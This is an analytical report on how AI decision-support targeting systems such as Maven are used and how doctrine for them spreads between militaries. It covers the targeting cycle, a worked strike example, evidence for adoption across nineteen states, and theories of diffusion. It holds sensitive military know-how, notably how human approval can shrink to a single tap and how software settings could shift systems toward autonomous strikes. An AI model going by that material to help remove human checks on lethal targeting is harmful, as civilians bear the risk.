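# Forecasting how AI-assisted targeting doctrine spreads between state militaries

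## How AI-assisted targeting works

In AI-assisted targeting, a military uses software with artificial-intelligence components to help find possible targets, rank them and match weapons to them, while people decide whether to strike. Analysts call such software an AI decision-support system, meaning that it uses AI to process data and recommend something, such as a target, to a person who decides. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting and planning platform, which the data company Palantir builds and NATO has also bought. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 only to spot suspected militants in drone video. US forces used the system in 2026 to help strike some 13,000 targets in Iran. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a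 Washington think tank, says the system had about 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

One military can adopt both targeting software and targeting doctrine from another. Doctrine is the written rules and settled practice that determine who may approve which targets, on what evidence and after what checks. The software is used at particular points in that process, so this section describes the doctrine first.

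### The targeting cycle and the software in it

*AJP-3.9*, the joint targeting doctrine that NATO issued in November 2021, divides targeting into a six-phase cycle that begins long before a strike and continues after it. US doctrine uses nearly the same six phases.

1. Intent and guidance. Governments and senior commanders set the aims, the classes of target that forces may attack and the limits on attacking them. They also settle who holds target engagement authority, the power to approve a strike, and how far down the ranks that person may delegate it. AI contributes little here beyond searching and summarising documents.
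2. Target development. Staff study the enemy as a set of connected systems, pick out the parts that matter most, and check each candidate against the commander's aims and the law of war. Candidates that pass go on a target list, sometimes with restrictions; places that forces must not attack go on a no-strike list. AI does much of its work in this phase. Vision models mark objects in satellite and drone imagery, and the platform lays those marks on one map with radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports.
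3. Capabilities analysis. Specialists work out which weapon would have the wanted effect and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Maven includes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft, guns or missiles available for a given strike.
4. Decision and assignment. The commander approves a list in order of priority and assigns forces to it. With a language model attached, Maven can generate target lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.
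5. Planning and execution. Units turn the list into missions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has described Maven generating courses of action that cover the line of attack and the munition, which is a good part of what an order contains. A user can then order the strike from the same screen.
6. Assessment. Analysts judge whether the strike had the wanted effect, and their answer feeds the next round. The platform shows live video of the site, and Klare describes it reviewing damage reports and producing fresh target lists within minutes.

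The argument for automating the second phase is that there are too few analysts to examine all the data. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the firm's imagery. Combining data from different sources used to take up even more of analysts' time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that his people spent 97 percent of their time getting data together and 3 percent analysing it. By 2024 the Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data feeds.

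Language models, which came later, let analysts ask questions in plain English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026) that Maven can sift large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. An anonymous US intelligence official has estimated that vision models brought a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models a further fivefold gain, but there is no account of how these gains were measured.

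Some of the gain from AI-assisted targeting platforms may not come from AI. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, describes the platforms as primarily aids to integration and workflow. They put into one program the information that large staffs used to move between many. The Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. A military that buys such a platform may therefore not get the American results immediately. When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied two further military uses for such software in 2026, it found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which was in individual units' slide decks and spreadsheets.

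Staff carry out the six phases differently depending on how much time they have. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know about early enough to put in a plan. Preparing a strike on a headquarters or a bridge may take days or weeks, and US air planners traditionally allow 72 hours to build each day's sorties. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours, so staff run the same checks in hours or minutes and often divert an aircraft already in the air. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes equating the two terms with "fixed" and "mobile" as a mistake, since planners can schedule attacks on most moving targets. Some strikes combine features of both types. For an "on-call" target, planners prepare the strike in advance and launch it whenever the target appears.

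Faster software could help most in dynamic targeting, but that is also where it puts the most pressure on the time available for checks. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), the coalition flew 686 missions against dynamic targets and 156 against a special class of urgent targets (leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction) in 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or about 28 missions a day in total. Tollast and colleagues expect hundreds of targets a day in a large war.

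### One target, from alert to damage assessment

In this hypothetical example, a corps headquarters is hunting a mobile air-defence launcher. The order of events follows the Pentagon demonstrations that CSIS describes.

At 14:02 a satellite image arrives, and a vision model draws yellow boxes around three vehicles beside a grain store. An intelligence analyst opens each box. Two hold combine harvesters, and she rejects them. The third vehicle's shape fits its label, and the map shows that a listening post picked up an air-defence radar within 700 metres of it forty minutes earlier. A language model finds a report from last week that places a missile battery in the district. She confirms the label and nominates the vehicle as a target.

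An operations officer now checks the launcher against the lists. It belongs to a class of target that the plan already allows, but the grain store, 90 metres away, is on the no-strike list. The platform offers three options: rockets that could land in four minutes, a fighter twelve minutes out with fuel for one pass, and an armed drone that needs twenty-five minutes and carries the smallest warhead. It ranks the rockets first because they are fastest. The legal adviser and the weapons specialist object to the rockets because of their blast radius. The officer with engagement authority chooses the drone, accepting that the launcher may drive off before it arrives, and approves the strike at 14:16. The order goes out from the same screen. The drone's crew check the vehicle once more through their own camera, then fire.

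Video taken afterwards shows the launcher burning and an undamaged radar vehicle under netting thirty metres away. The analyst logs the damage and opens a new candidate target, which restarts the cycle.

People made every judgement in that sequence, but they based most of them on what the screen showed. If nobody had put the grain store on the no-strike list, everyone in the room would have thought the rockets were the right choice. Stanley defends the system by arguing that humans and machines can catch each other's mistakes. That works when the human has information from another source or time to check the machine's output. The drone crew provides a real second check by looking through the camera. An officer who glances at a ranked list and agrees with the top option adds much less, a habit researchers call automation bias.

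### Autonomous weapons, older software and the hard case

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. With a decision-support system, a person has to approve the target before anything fires. The distinction depends on who decides, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. Some naval guns for shooting down incoming missiles have had an automatic mode for decades, based on fairly simple rules. Maven is far more sophisticated, but an officer approves the targets.

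AI targeting systems differ from older command software in how they reach an answer. The US Army's artillery system AFATDS, in service since the 1990s, ranks fire missions and proposes guns according to priorities and tables that the unit enters, so an officer can trace an odd answer to a rule. A vision model learns from examples, so nobody can trace a mistake, such as labelling a harvester a launcher, to a particular rule. Its error rate also varies with conditions. US soldiers who used Maven in exercises noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. Modern platforms combine both kinds of software, using conventional arithmetic to compare strike options by distance and fuel for targets that a vision model has detected.

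A targeting system can reduce the human role to little more than a tap. *Special Report*, Rozouvan's article for the defence publisher Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir staff in May 2026 and describes software that can pass a target from sensor to weapon once a human operator approves it. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on by phone or tablet. In another example, the software sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile.

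Both examples are decision support under the definition above, because a person approves a particular target and nothing launches without that approval. The tap is a decision to strike if doctrine delegates engagement authority to the soldier; otherwise it is a nomination that a superior must approve. How much of a check the tap provides also depends on whether the soldier can see the target, has time to refuse, and would face consequences for refusing. The aircraft example appears safer because the pilot is a second person who can decline.

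The same targeting chain could also run without human approval. Tollast and colleagues outline a scenario in which a drone investigates a satellite detection and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit, with no human involved. Palantir's UK defence lead, Polly Scully, told Janes that a human stays in the loop, and also that the customer decides, within the law, how far to automate. If so, a military could move from decision support to autonomy by changing a permission, without a new purchase that outsiders could notice. Britain's planners for a national targeting network already list "automation by default, human by exception" among their principles, though what counts as an exception remains open.

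### Twenty people against two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven is a staffing comparison from a CSET policy brief. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, had used Maven and roughly 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 Iraq invasion. That cell, widely regarded as the most efficient in US history, had more than 2,000 people.

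The result came out of Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that the corps started in 2020. A corps general said it began as practice in feeding wide-area surveillance data through AI and sending the resulting targets digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk 2024). The exercises range from simulations to live fire against practice targets, and developers revised the software in 90-day cycles between them. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors from June 2023 to February 2024 and watched one development exercise. A side-by-side trial was impossible because the 2003 cell no longer existed.

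The figure of 2,000 probably comes from the Air Force's own count for 2003, although neither document makes the link. That count gives 1,966 people in the entire air operations centre in Saudi Arabia on 21 March, up from 672 before the war. If this is the source, the comparison sets a small cell against a headquarters that ran more than 41,000 sorties in 30 days, including refuelling and airlift, and for which hunting urgent targets was one task among many. The comparison also undercounts the people behind the new system. At least 21 companies worked on it, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. Twenty years of better networks would have reduced the staff needed to some extent even without the system.

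The comparison also leaves out most of what a law-of-war adviser would want to know. Probasco does not say how "performance" was measured and gives no rate of wrong identifications or civilian harm. Tollast and colleagues expect an enemy to hide among houses and broadcast false radio signals, which practice targets do not do. CSIS and CSET both restated the result in 2026, but both took it from the 2024 brief, so they add no independent support.

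Still, it is believable that these platforms reduce the number of targeting staff. The RUSI paper also concludes that they do, and Cukor's complaint about time lost to gathering data suggests the savings would come from that work. The hundred-to-one ratio is harder to believe. According to the same brief, Army leaders next wanted firing units to make a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If a cell of 20 made all those decisions and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

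## What counts as adoption, and which states had adopted by December 2026

Counting adopters requires a test that separates doctrine from software, and a standard of evidence for each kind of adoption. An army could buy the platform that those 20 soldiers used and still approve targets as it did before. Another army could keep its old software but copy the American practice of letting a small cell handle most targets. A forecaster who counted software contracts would record the first army as an adopter and miss the second.

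### Doctrine and software

Targeting doctrine consists of rules and settled practice. Tollast and colleagues describe the several documents that contain the written part of Britain's doctrine. A Targeting and Effects Directive defines the targets and sets out who can take which decisions. Rules of engagement specify when forces may use their weapons. Further guidance covers strikes that may harm civilians, including when in planning commanders can approve one. Ministers and senior officials make the decisions on the most sensitive targets themselves.

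A military can change its doctrine a good deal without publishing anything, because practice can change under existing rules. During the counter-terrorism campaigns of the past two decades, a planned strike might come once every few weeks, and British ministers got used to following sensitive operations closely. They could not do that in a war with hundreds of strikes a day. Tollast and colleagues expect junior commanders to approve most strikes in such a war, and they think the obstacle is more habit than procedure, since existing rules already allow delegation.

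To see the difference between doctrine and software, suppose two armies use the same program to hunt mobile missile launchers. In the first, a colonel approves each strike after hearing from a legal adviser. The second has a new rule that lets a captain approve a strike alone if the program's confidence score is above 90 percent and no protected building stands within 200 metres. The first army could still follow its procedure with the program switched off, but the second army's rule depends on the score, so only the second has changed its doctrine for the software.

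Doctrine is harder to distinguish from software when the software contains the rules. In *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which tells companies what the UK Ministry of Defence wants from a new national targeting network, the ministry asks for "policy-as-code", meaning rules that the software itself enforces. If the captain's 200 metres were a setting, a technician could change it to 100 overnight without altering any printed rule. That would be a change of doctrine, as hard to notice from outside as a switch from decision support to autonomy. Tollast and colleagues similarly warn that digital systems may become inextricable from the policies that guide targeting.

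### Four marks of adoption

Adoption shows up in four ways, or marks, and a state may show one without another.

- Access. People in the state's military can use an AI decision-support system for targeting, because the state bought or built one or because an ally shares its own. The usual evidence is a contract notice or an official budget, together with some sign that the supplier delivered.
- Fielding. The state's own headquarters use a system in their everyday work, outside trials. Evidence would be the names of units that have it, numbers of trained users, or a budget line that runs for several years.
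- Doctrine. The state has changed its rules or practice on approving targets because of the software. A dated document that refers to the software would prove it. Failing that, several insiders would have to agree on what changed.
- Combat use. Staff used the system to find, rank or assign targets that their forces then attacked. Proof requires a named system, a named campaign and at least one source other than the military that ran the system or the company that sold it.

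Official documents can make adoption look more or less advanced than it is. In January 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence (2026) announced a three-year, £180 million framework for decision-support software. A framework is a list of approved suppliers with a ceiling on spending, so the announcement alone did not deliver any software. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* says the 26 companies on the list will develop "autonomous targeting systems", but the ministry describes tools that support a decision. Secrecy can also hide real adoption. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Battlefield Information System* (2025), a notice about urgent improvements to the British Army's targeting software, officials blacked out the platform's name and judged that only the existing supplier could do the work. The notice shows that Britain depends on one firm's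 product, but not which product.

Some common signs of interest in military AI do not count toward adoption. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a study-group paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023. Militaries also use AI for maintenance forecasts and war games, so the total is weak evidence about targeting. The same paper lists official principles for military AI in several countries, such as reliability and traceability. Endorsing these does not change who may approve a strike. A small state that licenses a general-purpose language model does not have a targeting system until somebody connects the model to targeting data.

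### An officer at NATO's headquarters

NATO has bought Maven for its own command. A member state with a small army and no targeting software of its own might post a major there for three years. She would learn the system, build target lists on it in exercises, and return to a headquarters that plans artillery fire with radios and spreadsheets.

A NATO member whose officers use Maven only through the alliance has access to an AI decision-support system but has not fielded one. Its commanders at home cannot open Maven, and the country would lose that access if NATO let its licence lapse. Its doctrine has not changed either. The alliance's own targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, is more than three years older than NATO's purchase of Maven, so even a member that follows it exactly is not following rules written for the software.

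Combat use is a hard criterion for adoption to apply when allies fight together. Suppose a major from one ally nominated a target, a Danish general approved it, and an American jet struck it. All three governments could claim the strike as their own. Since doctrine is mostly about approval, the simplest rule is to count the strike as combat use by the state whose officer approved the target, in this case Denmark.

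A forecaster should also count alliance access separately from national access. NATO has 32 members, so counting its purchase in the usual way would turn one contract into 32 adoptions. NATO's access also does not give it much capacity yet. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre in Germany, argues that the alliance cannot handle hundreds of targets a day. It proposes a remedy that includes cloud computing and AI, but warns that technology is only part of the answer.

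### Combat use ahead of the rules

Ukrainian forces used AI tools in combat before any outsider could identify a rule about them. According to Mishra and colleagues, Ukrainian forces used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, which helped them make precise long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. Tollast and colleagues name Avengers, a Ukrainian-made targeting platform, alongside Maven. Ukraine also has DELTA, which includes a module for planning and directing fire, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

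Together these accounts are enough to establish access, fielding and combat use. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation also credits DELTA with supporting up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. This figure is limited evidence of AI-assisted targeting because it is a peak, it comes from a government with a stake in the system's reputation, and much of what a digital command system does requires no AI. It is unknown how many of the 2,000 strikes involved a machine's recommendation.

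Whether Ukraine has adopted a doctrine is much harder to settle, because the published descriptions cover software and strikes but not who may approve a target that the software proposed. It probably has, since four years of daily use must have produced some settled practice, and settled practice is part of doctrine. Ukraine's entry for doctrine still stays open until someone describes what changed. If long use were enough, every army that used such a system in a long war would earn the doctrine mark automatically, and the mark would add no information.

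Israel's entry is undecided for another reason. Its Lavender and Gospel systems draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage, and Israeli forces have used them in war, so Israel meets three of the marks. Tollast and colleagues describe a dispute among scholars about the civilian harm in Gaza. Some attribute it to Israel's operating procedures and argue that any military will use such software in line with its existing respect for the law. On that view, Israel added new software to an old doctrine and does not meet the doctrine mark. Others see risks in the systems themselves. If the volume of machine-made targets led commanders to drop checks, doctrine did change, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Settling the question would require comparing the approval rules from before and after the systems were introduced, which outsiders do not have.

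### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain's position is nearly the reverse of Ukraine's. Its officials have written a great deal about automated targeting, but its armed forces have so far used it little outside exercises.

The Ministry of Defence announced the Digital Targeting Web in May 2025. It is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and "effectors", which range from artillery to radio jamming. The government set aside more than £1 billion and added £1.8 billion in June 2026 (Rozouvan, *UK DIP 2026*). Ministers promised a minimum version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. According to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (November 2026), planners never intended the initiative to deliver a single product. POST likewise describes a series of interconnected systems, some of which the services already run. Britain may never field the web on a single date, so a count of adoptions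 has to be based on its parts.

The most advanced part of the targeting web that the public can follow is Asgard, an Army project that has moved quickly for defence. According to Army Technology, senior officers discussed the idea in July 2024, the government hired companies in January 2025, and soldiers tried a first version with British forces in Estonia that May. After the trial, General Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said the brigade there could act "ten times faster and ten times further" than a year before. Hundreds of soldiers used the web, as part of Asgard, in another exercise in May 2026.

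The tenfold figure comes from the Army itself. In October 2025, RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* criticised the programme for having few measures of outcome. A year later the institute was still recommending exercises at realistic scale to check whether the parts work together. The web may also be delayed because it depends on the Digital Backbone, a shared military network that POST reports is behind schedule. Britain clearly has access, but its fielding is at the trial stage.

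The doctrine mark depends on the planners' principle of "automation by default, human by exception", which the ministry's targeting staff presented in slides at an industry day in March 2026. Taken at face value, this would change who approves targets. The *Challenge Book*, also from March, includes the guiding principle "Assume automation; prove trust", but its requirements for decision support state that humans must stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, that means the machine decides and humans assist, but this is surely a drafting error, since the example beside it has human operators checking the AI's output.

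The two positions are compatible if the default covers fetching data, drafting target files and matching a weapon to a target, but not if it also covers approval. Practitioners told Tollast and colleagues different things about how their jobs would change, so the ministry had apparently not settled the matter internally.

Neither document grants any authority. British targeting policy still rests on two older internal publications, JSP 398 and JSP 900, and on NATO's *AJP-3.9*. A newer internal publication, JSP 936, covers the responsible use of AI. One senior policymaker told the RUSI researchers that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. A British officer approving a strike in December 2026 would look to those publications and the directive for the operation, and would find nothing there about humans being the exception. Britain therefore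 does not get the doctrine mark.

The slides still matter as a statement of intent. Another of their principles is that legal, ethical and security checks must speed operations up. Tollast and colleagues object that any check slows a process because it adds a step. If the principle were added to JSP 900, it would directly affect which checks an officer has to complete, and Britain's entry would change.

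### Maven inside the US military

The strongest evidence of fielding anywhere is for Maven. It had 100,000 users by September 2026, about double the 50,000 it had in January, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted by Harper. Mazol connected the rise with the war against Iran, which began on 28 February.

The numbers support him only in part. From CSIS's figure of about 20,000 users in May 2025, the total grew two and a half times in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after. More people joined during the war period, at least 50,000 against 30,000, but the rate of growth did not rise. Some of the later growth may also have come from orders. On 9 March, nine days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo telling the whole department to put Maven on a permanent footing. The data do not show how many people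 wanted the system after seeing it in a war and how many signed up because their commanders told them to.

Many of these users do not work on targeting. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has described the system supporting logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). By March 2026 all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a specialised field, already had Maven (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). Later growth therefore came partly from wider use inside each service. A broader Marine Corps licence took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*) and opened Maven to all the service's commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). By November, the Coast Guard was pursuing Maven too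 (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). A coast guard spends much of its time on rescues and law enforcement, so its accounts would add to the user total without adding much targeting.

Feinberg's memo set a deadline for making Maven a "programme of record", which would give it its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan and so protect it from one budget to the next. He wrote that the status would turn Maven from a "promising initiative" into an enduring capability, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Some reports, including Militarnyi's *US Selects Palantir’s Maven AI System for Operations Planning*, treated the memo as the award itself. The headline of DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) called the deadline aggressive. Under the plan that Tom's Hardware outlined, the Army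 would take over the contracts, oversight would pass to the Pentagon's AI office, and the new status would follow by 30 September. On 22 September, Harper was still describing the change as something Feinberg had ordered. Whether or not it was granted on time, the status affects how lasting Maven's fielding is and has no bearing on doctrine.

Spending supports the same conclusion. The Pentagon put $480 million into Maven in 2024 and raised the contract ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025. Mazol was concerned about computing power. The department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and it has asked Congress to fund secure ones.

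The US has clearly used AI-assisted targeting in combat. According to Stanley, US forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The figure comes from the Pentagon, but independent researchers agree on the scale of the campaign. Tollast and colleagues attribute that scale largely to decades of collected data, which another country would not receive with a software licence.

The US entry for doctrine is, surprisingly, only partial, and the evidence for it comes from officials alone. Stanley has said that the operational staff who receive the software take the targeting process "and they reconstruct it", which is in effect an official claim that practice has changed. An Army major who heads a joint doctrine team at the National Guard Bureau attended a Maven class in February 2026, so at least one person who writes doctrine was learning the system. Neither is evidence of a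 specific rule change. A corps that hunts urgent targets with 20 people has probably changed who checks what, but the accounts of its exercises focus on speed and staffing.

### Nineteen states in December 2026

The table applies the four marks to nineteen states. "Open" means public evidence does not settle the question. "Via NATO" means the alliance's Maven is the only system counted for that state, inferred from the state's membership rather than from a published list of users. A dash means the count does not cover the point, not that the answer is no. An asterisk marks a claim that rests only on the word of the state or the vendor.

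| State | Access | Fielding | Doctrine | Combat use | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Partial* | Yes | Strong, except on doctrine; over 100,000 users* |
| Israel | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes | Strong on use, weak on approval rules |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes | Good on use; up to 2,000 strikes a day* |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Trials | No | Exercises only | Strong on access and policy; tenfold gain in speed* |
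| France | Via NATO | Open | Open | Open | Weak |
| Turkey | Via NATO | Open | Open | Open | Weak |
| Germany | Via NATO | – | – | – | Inference only |
| Poland | Via NATO | – | – | – | Inference only |
| China | Open | Open | Open | Open | Weak; no named targeting system |
| India | Open | Open | Open | Open | Weak; AI principles only |
| UAE | Open | Open | Open | Open | Weak; investments only |
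| Saudi Arabia | Open | Open | Open | Open | Weak; industrial plans only |
| Russia | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pakistan | – | – | – | – | – |
| Japan | – | – | – | – | – |
| South Korea | – | – | – | – | – |
| Taiwan | – | – | – | – | – |
| Australia | – | – | – | – | – |
| Singapore | – | – | – | – | – |

China's row is the most likely to understate actual adoption. Chinese leaders made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI across the armed forces, an official goal in 2020, and Mishra and colleagues report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations. That is evidence of AI in training and planning, but a military that publishes little about its operations could have fielded targeting software without outsiders finding evidence of it.

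The Middle Eastern entries are open because the evidence does not show whether these states use AI systems that recommend targets to commanders. *Tecnologías militares basadas en IA en Oriente Medio*, a summary of work by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, covers Turkey's home-built AI weapons and the UAE's investments in Israeli and American arms firms. Neither establishes adoption, because a weapon can contain AI without recommending targets to a commander, and a state can invest in a firm without using its products. Bazoobandi (2025) finds Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all moving from foreign suppliers towards production at home. If that continues, their first targeting systems may be domestic and leave no export record.

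France has its own project, Arcadia, and France's access entry should become a plain yes if French headquarters can use it. Several of the seven states whose rows contain only dashes have probably adopted AI-assisted targeting. Russia has been fighting a large war since 2022 against an enemy that has such tools, and Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore have the money and the engineers to adopt them.

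The totals below are therefore minimums, and the forecast should treat them that way. Each row adds up to nineteen.

| Mark | Shown | Partial or in trials | Not shown | Open | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, including through NATO | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Access to a national system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Fielding | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Doctrine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Combat use | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

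## Why some military innovations spread and others stall

Eight of the nineteen states in the count have access to an AI targeting system, but there is little evidence that any of them has rewritten its targeting doctrine around one. Secrecy explains some of that gap, although theories of diffusion, the spread of a technology or practice between states, suggest that much of it is real. Political scientists have five main explanations of why states adopt some military innovations and not others, and these lead to different forecasts of how soon states with the software will change their doctrine.

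### Copying what wins wars

Kenneth Waltz set the terms of the debate in his 1979 book on international politics. He argued that no authority stands above states to protect them, and that a state that fights less well than its rivals may lose territory or its independence. He concluded that states study one another's victories and copy the methods behind them, so their armed forces grow alike. *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (Resende-Santos, 2007) extends this idea to explain why states imitate whole military systems. Its cases are Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which built mass armies on European models around 1900.

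Argentina is a difficult case for the theory that rivals quickly copy each other's militaries, because it copied late. It kept its old army for a decade after Chile began copying, and Resende-Santos's chapter *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* (2009) attributes the delay to something other than money. A defender of the theory can answer that the delay ended once the danger was plain. In 1896 the war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warned that countries could no longer improvise armies, and Argentina prepared to match its neighbours. The theory would then still predict that rivals converge, but not that they do so quickly. In a forecast that runs only to 2031, a ten-year lag has the same effect as a failure to adopt.

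If competition drives diffusion, states with dangerous neighbours will buy targeting software first, soon after a war in which it appears to have worked. They will also copy the doctrine, because a rival's advantage comes from the software and the procedures together. But before copying either, they have to decide what won the war. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Steckler (2026) finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes on Iran without bringing strategic success. A general staff studying that campaign could reasonably conclude that there is nothing in it to copy.

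### Money and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a military needs adoption capacity, meaning the money and organisational flexibility to take up an innovation, as well as the desire for it. The financial requirement depends mainly on the cost per unit, which tends to be lower when the technology also has civilian buyers. The organisational requirement depends on how far a military must change its recruiting, training and operations. As either requirement rises, the innovation spreads more slowly and fewer states attempt to adopt it.

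Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to reorganise itself. The Royal Navy invented them in 1918, but battleship officers were in charge and used them mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into floating airfields. The Soviet Union had the money and tried for decades to adopt carriers, but failed. Nuclear weapons are also very expensive, but a military can use them without reorganising itself.

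Suicide bombing costs little money but can be hard for established groups to adopt. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz cites an estimate of $150 for a bomb. Established groups such as the Palestine Liberation Organisation and the Provisional IRA did not adopt the tactic when it appeared in the early 1980s. They had trained their members to escape and to withstand interrogation, and some of their leaders owed their standing to older methods. Al Qaeda was new enough to be flexible and had money and volunteers, but it still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before bombing two American embassies in 1998.

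The spread of suicide attacks is the most disputed of these cases. Horowitz studied 233 groups, 41 of which used suicide attacks, and found that younger groups were more likely to use them. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, argued in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) that the case does not support his theory. Horowitz had measured each group's age from its founding to 2006, whether or not it still existed, so a group that existed only in 1983 counted as 23 years old. In a later reply, *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), they pointed out that 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the tactic was already famous. When they also controlled for how heavily mechanised each group's enemy was, the theory's key variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models.

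Horowitz answered that the age measure was sound, because his prediction was about whether a group formed before the tactic first appeared. He also objected that armoured vehicles reveal little about the police stations and buses that bombers attack. His second point is fair, but the first does not solve the problem. Groups that formed later had also seen more attacks to imitate, so a founding date cannot show whether they adopted the tactic because they were more flexible or because they had seen more of it. The Gillis accept that organisational obstacles slow other innovations, including drones, so their criticism leaves much of the theory intact. It does weaken the forecast for targeting doctrine, which, like suicide bombing, is cheap to acquire and hard for an established organisation to absorb.

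A more general complaint is that the theory can become circular. *Book Review*, an essay on Horowitz's 2010 book, warns that it is easy to credit a military with organisational capacity just because it adopted something. It also cites North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite its poverty because it wanted them badly enough. Horowitz replies that motive may explain which states try, while capacity explains which succeed. He avoids circularity by measuring capacity before the innovation appears, based on how broadly a military defines its job, how much it spends on experiments, and how long ago it lost a major war or its state changed regime. By the last measure, Armenia's army, which lost a war in 2020, should accept new approval rules more easily than Britain's.

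The theory implies fast diffusion for software. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) notes that training an algorithm can take a lot of computing hardware, but running it afterward takes far less. He expected AI to appeal to rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, Canada and much of Europe, because it replaces soldiers who are hard to recruit. He also judged Project Maven easy to adopt because software that sorts drone footage improves an existing job and does not threaten fighter pilots or anyone else of high status.

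That judgement was made when Maven mainly marked objects in video. A platform that lets 20 people do the work of a much larger staff threatens the rest of that staff and the officers who command them. Buying the platform remains easy, but an army that wants the staff savings has to reorganise, and one that lets captains approve strikes has to take authority away from colonels. On Horowitz's reasoning, doctrine should spread slowly, and the first armies to change it should keep their lead for years.

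### Know-how that resists copying

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) focuses on building weapons more than organising armies. It argues that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters even with foreign investment and industrial espionage. Much of the knowledge is tacit, held in the experience of thousands of engineers and never recorded in blueprints.

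Mauro Gilli argued in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that determination does not shorten the time a state needs to learn. He was replying to political scientists who had objected that a determined state will eventually succeed. China had worked on military jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. China has since put large numbers of stealth fighters into service with Chinese engines. This progress fits the Gillis' claim that imitation is slow but possible, though it also shows that such a lead can be short.

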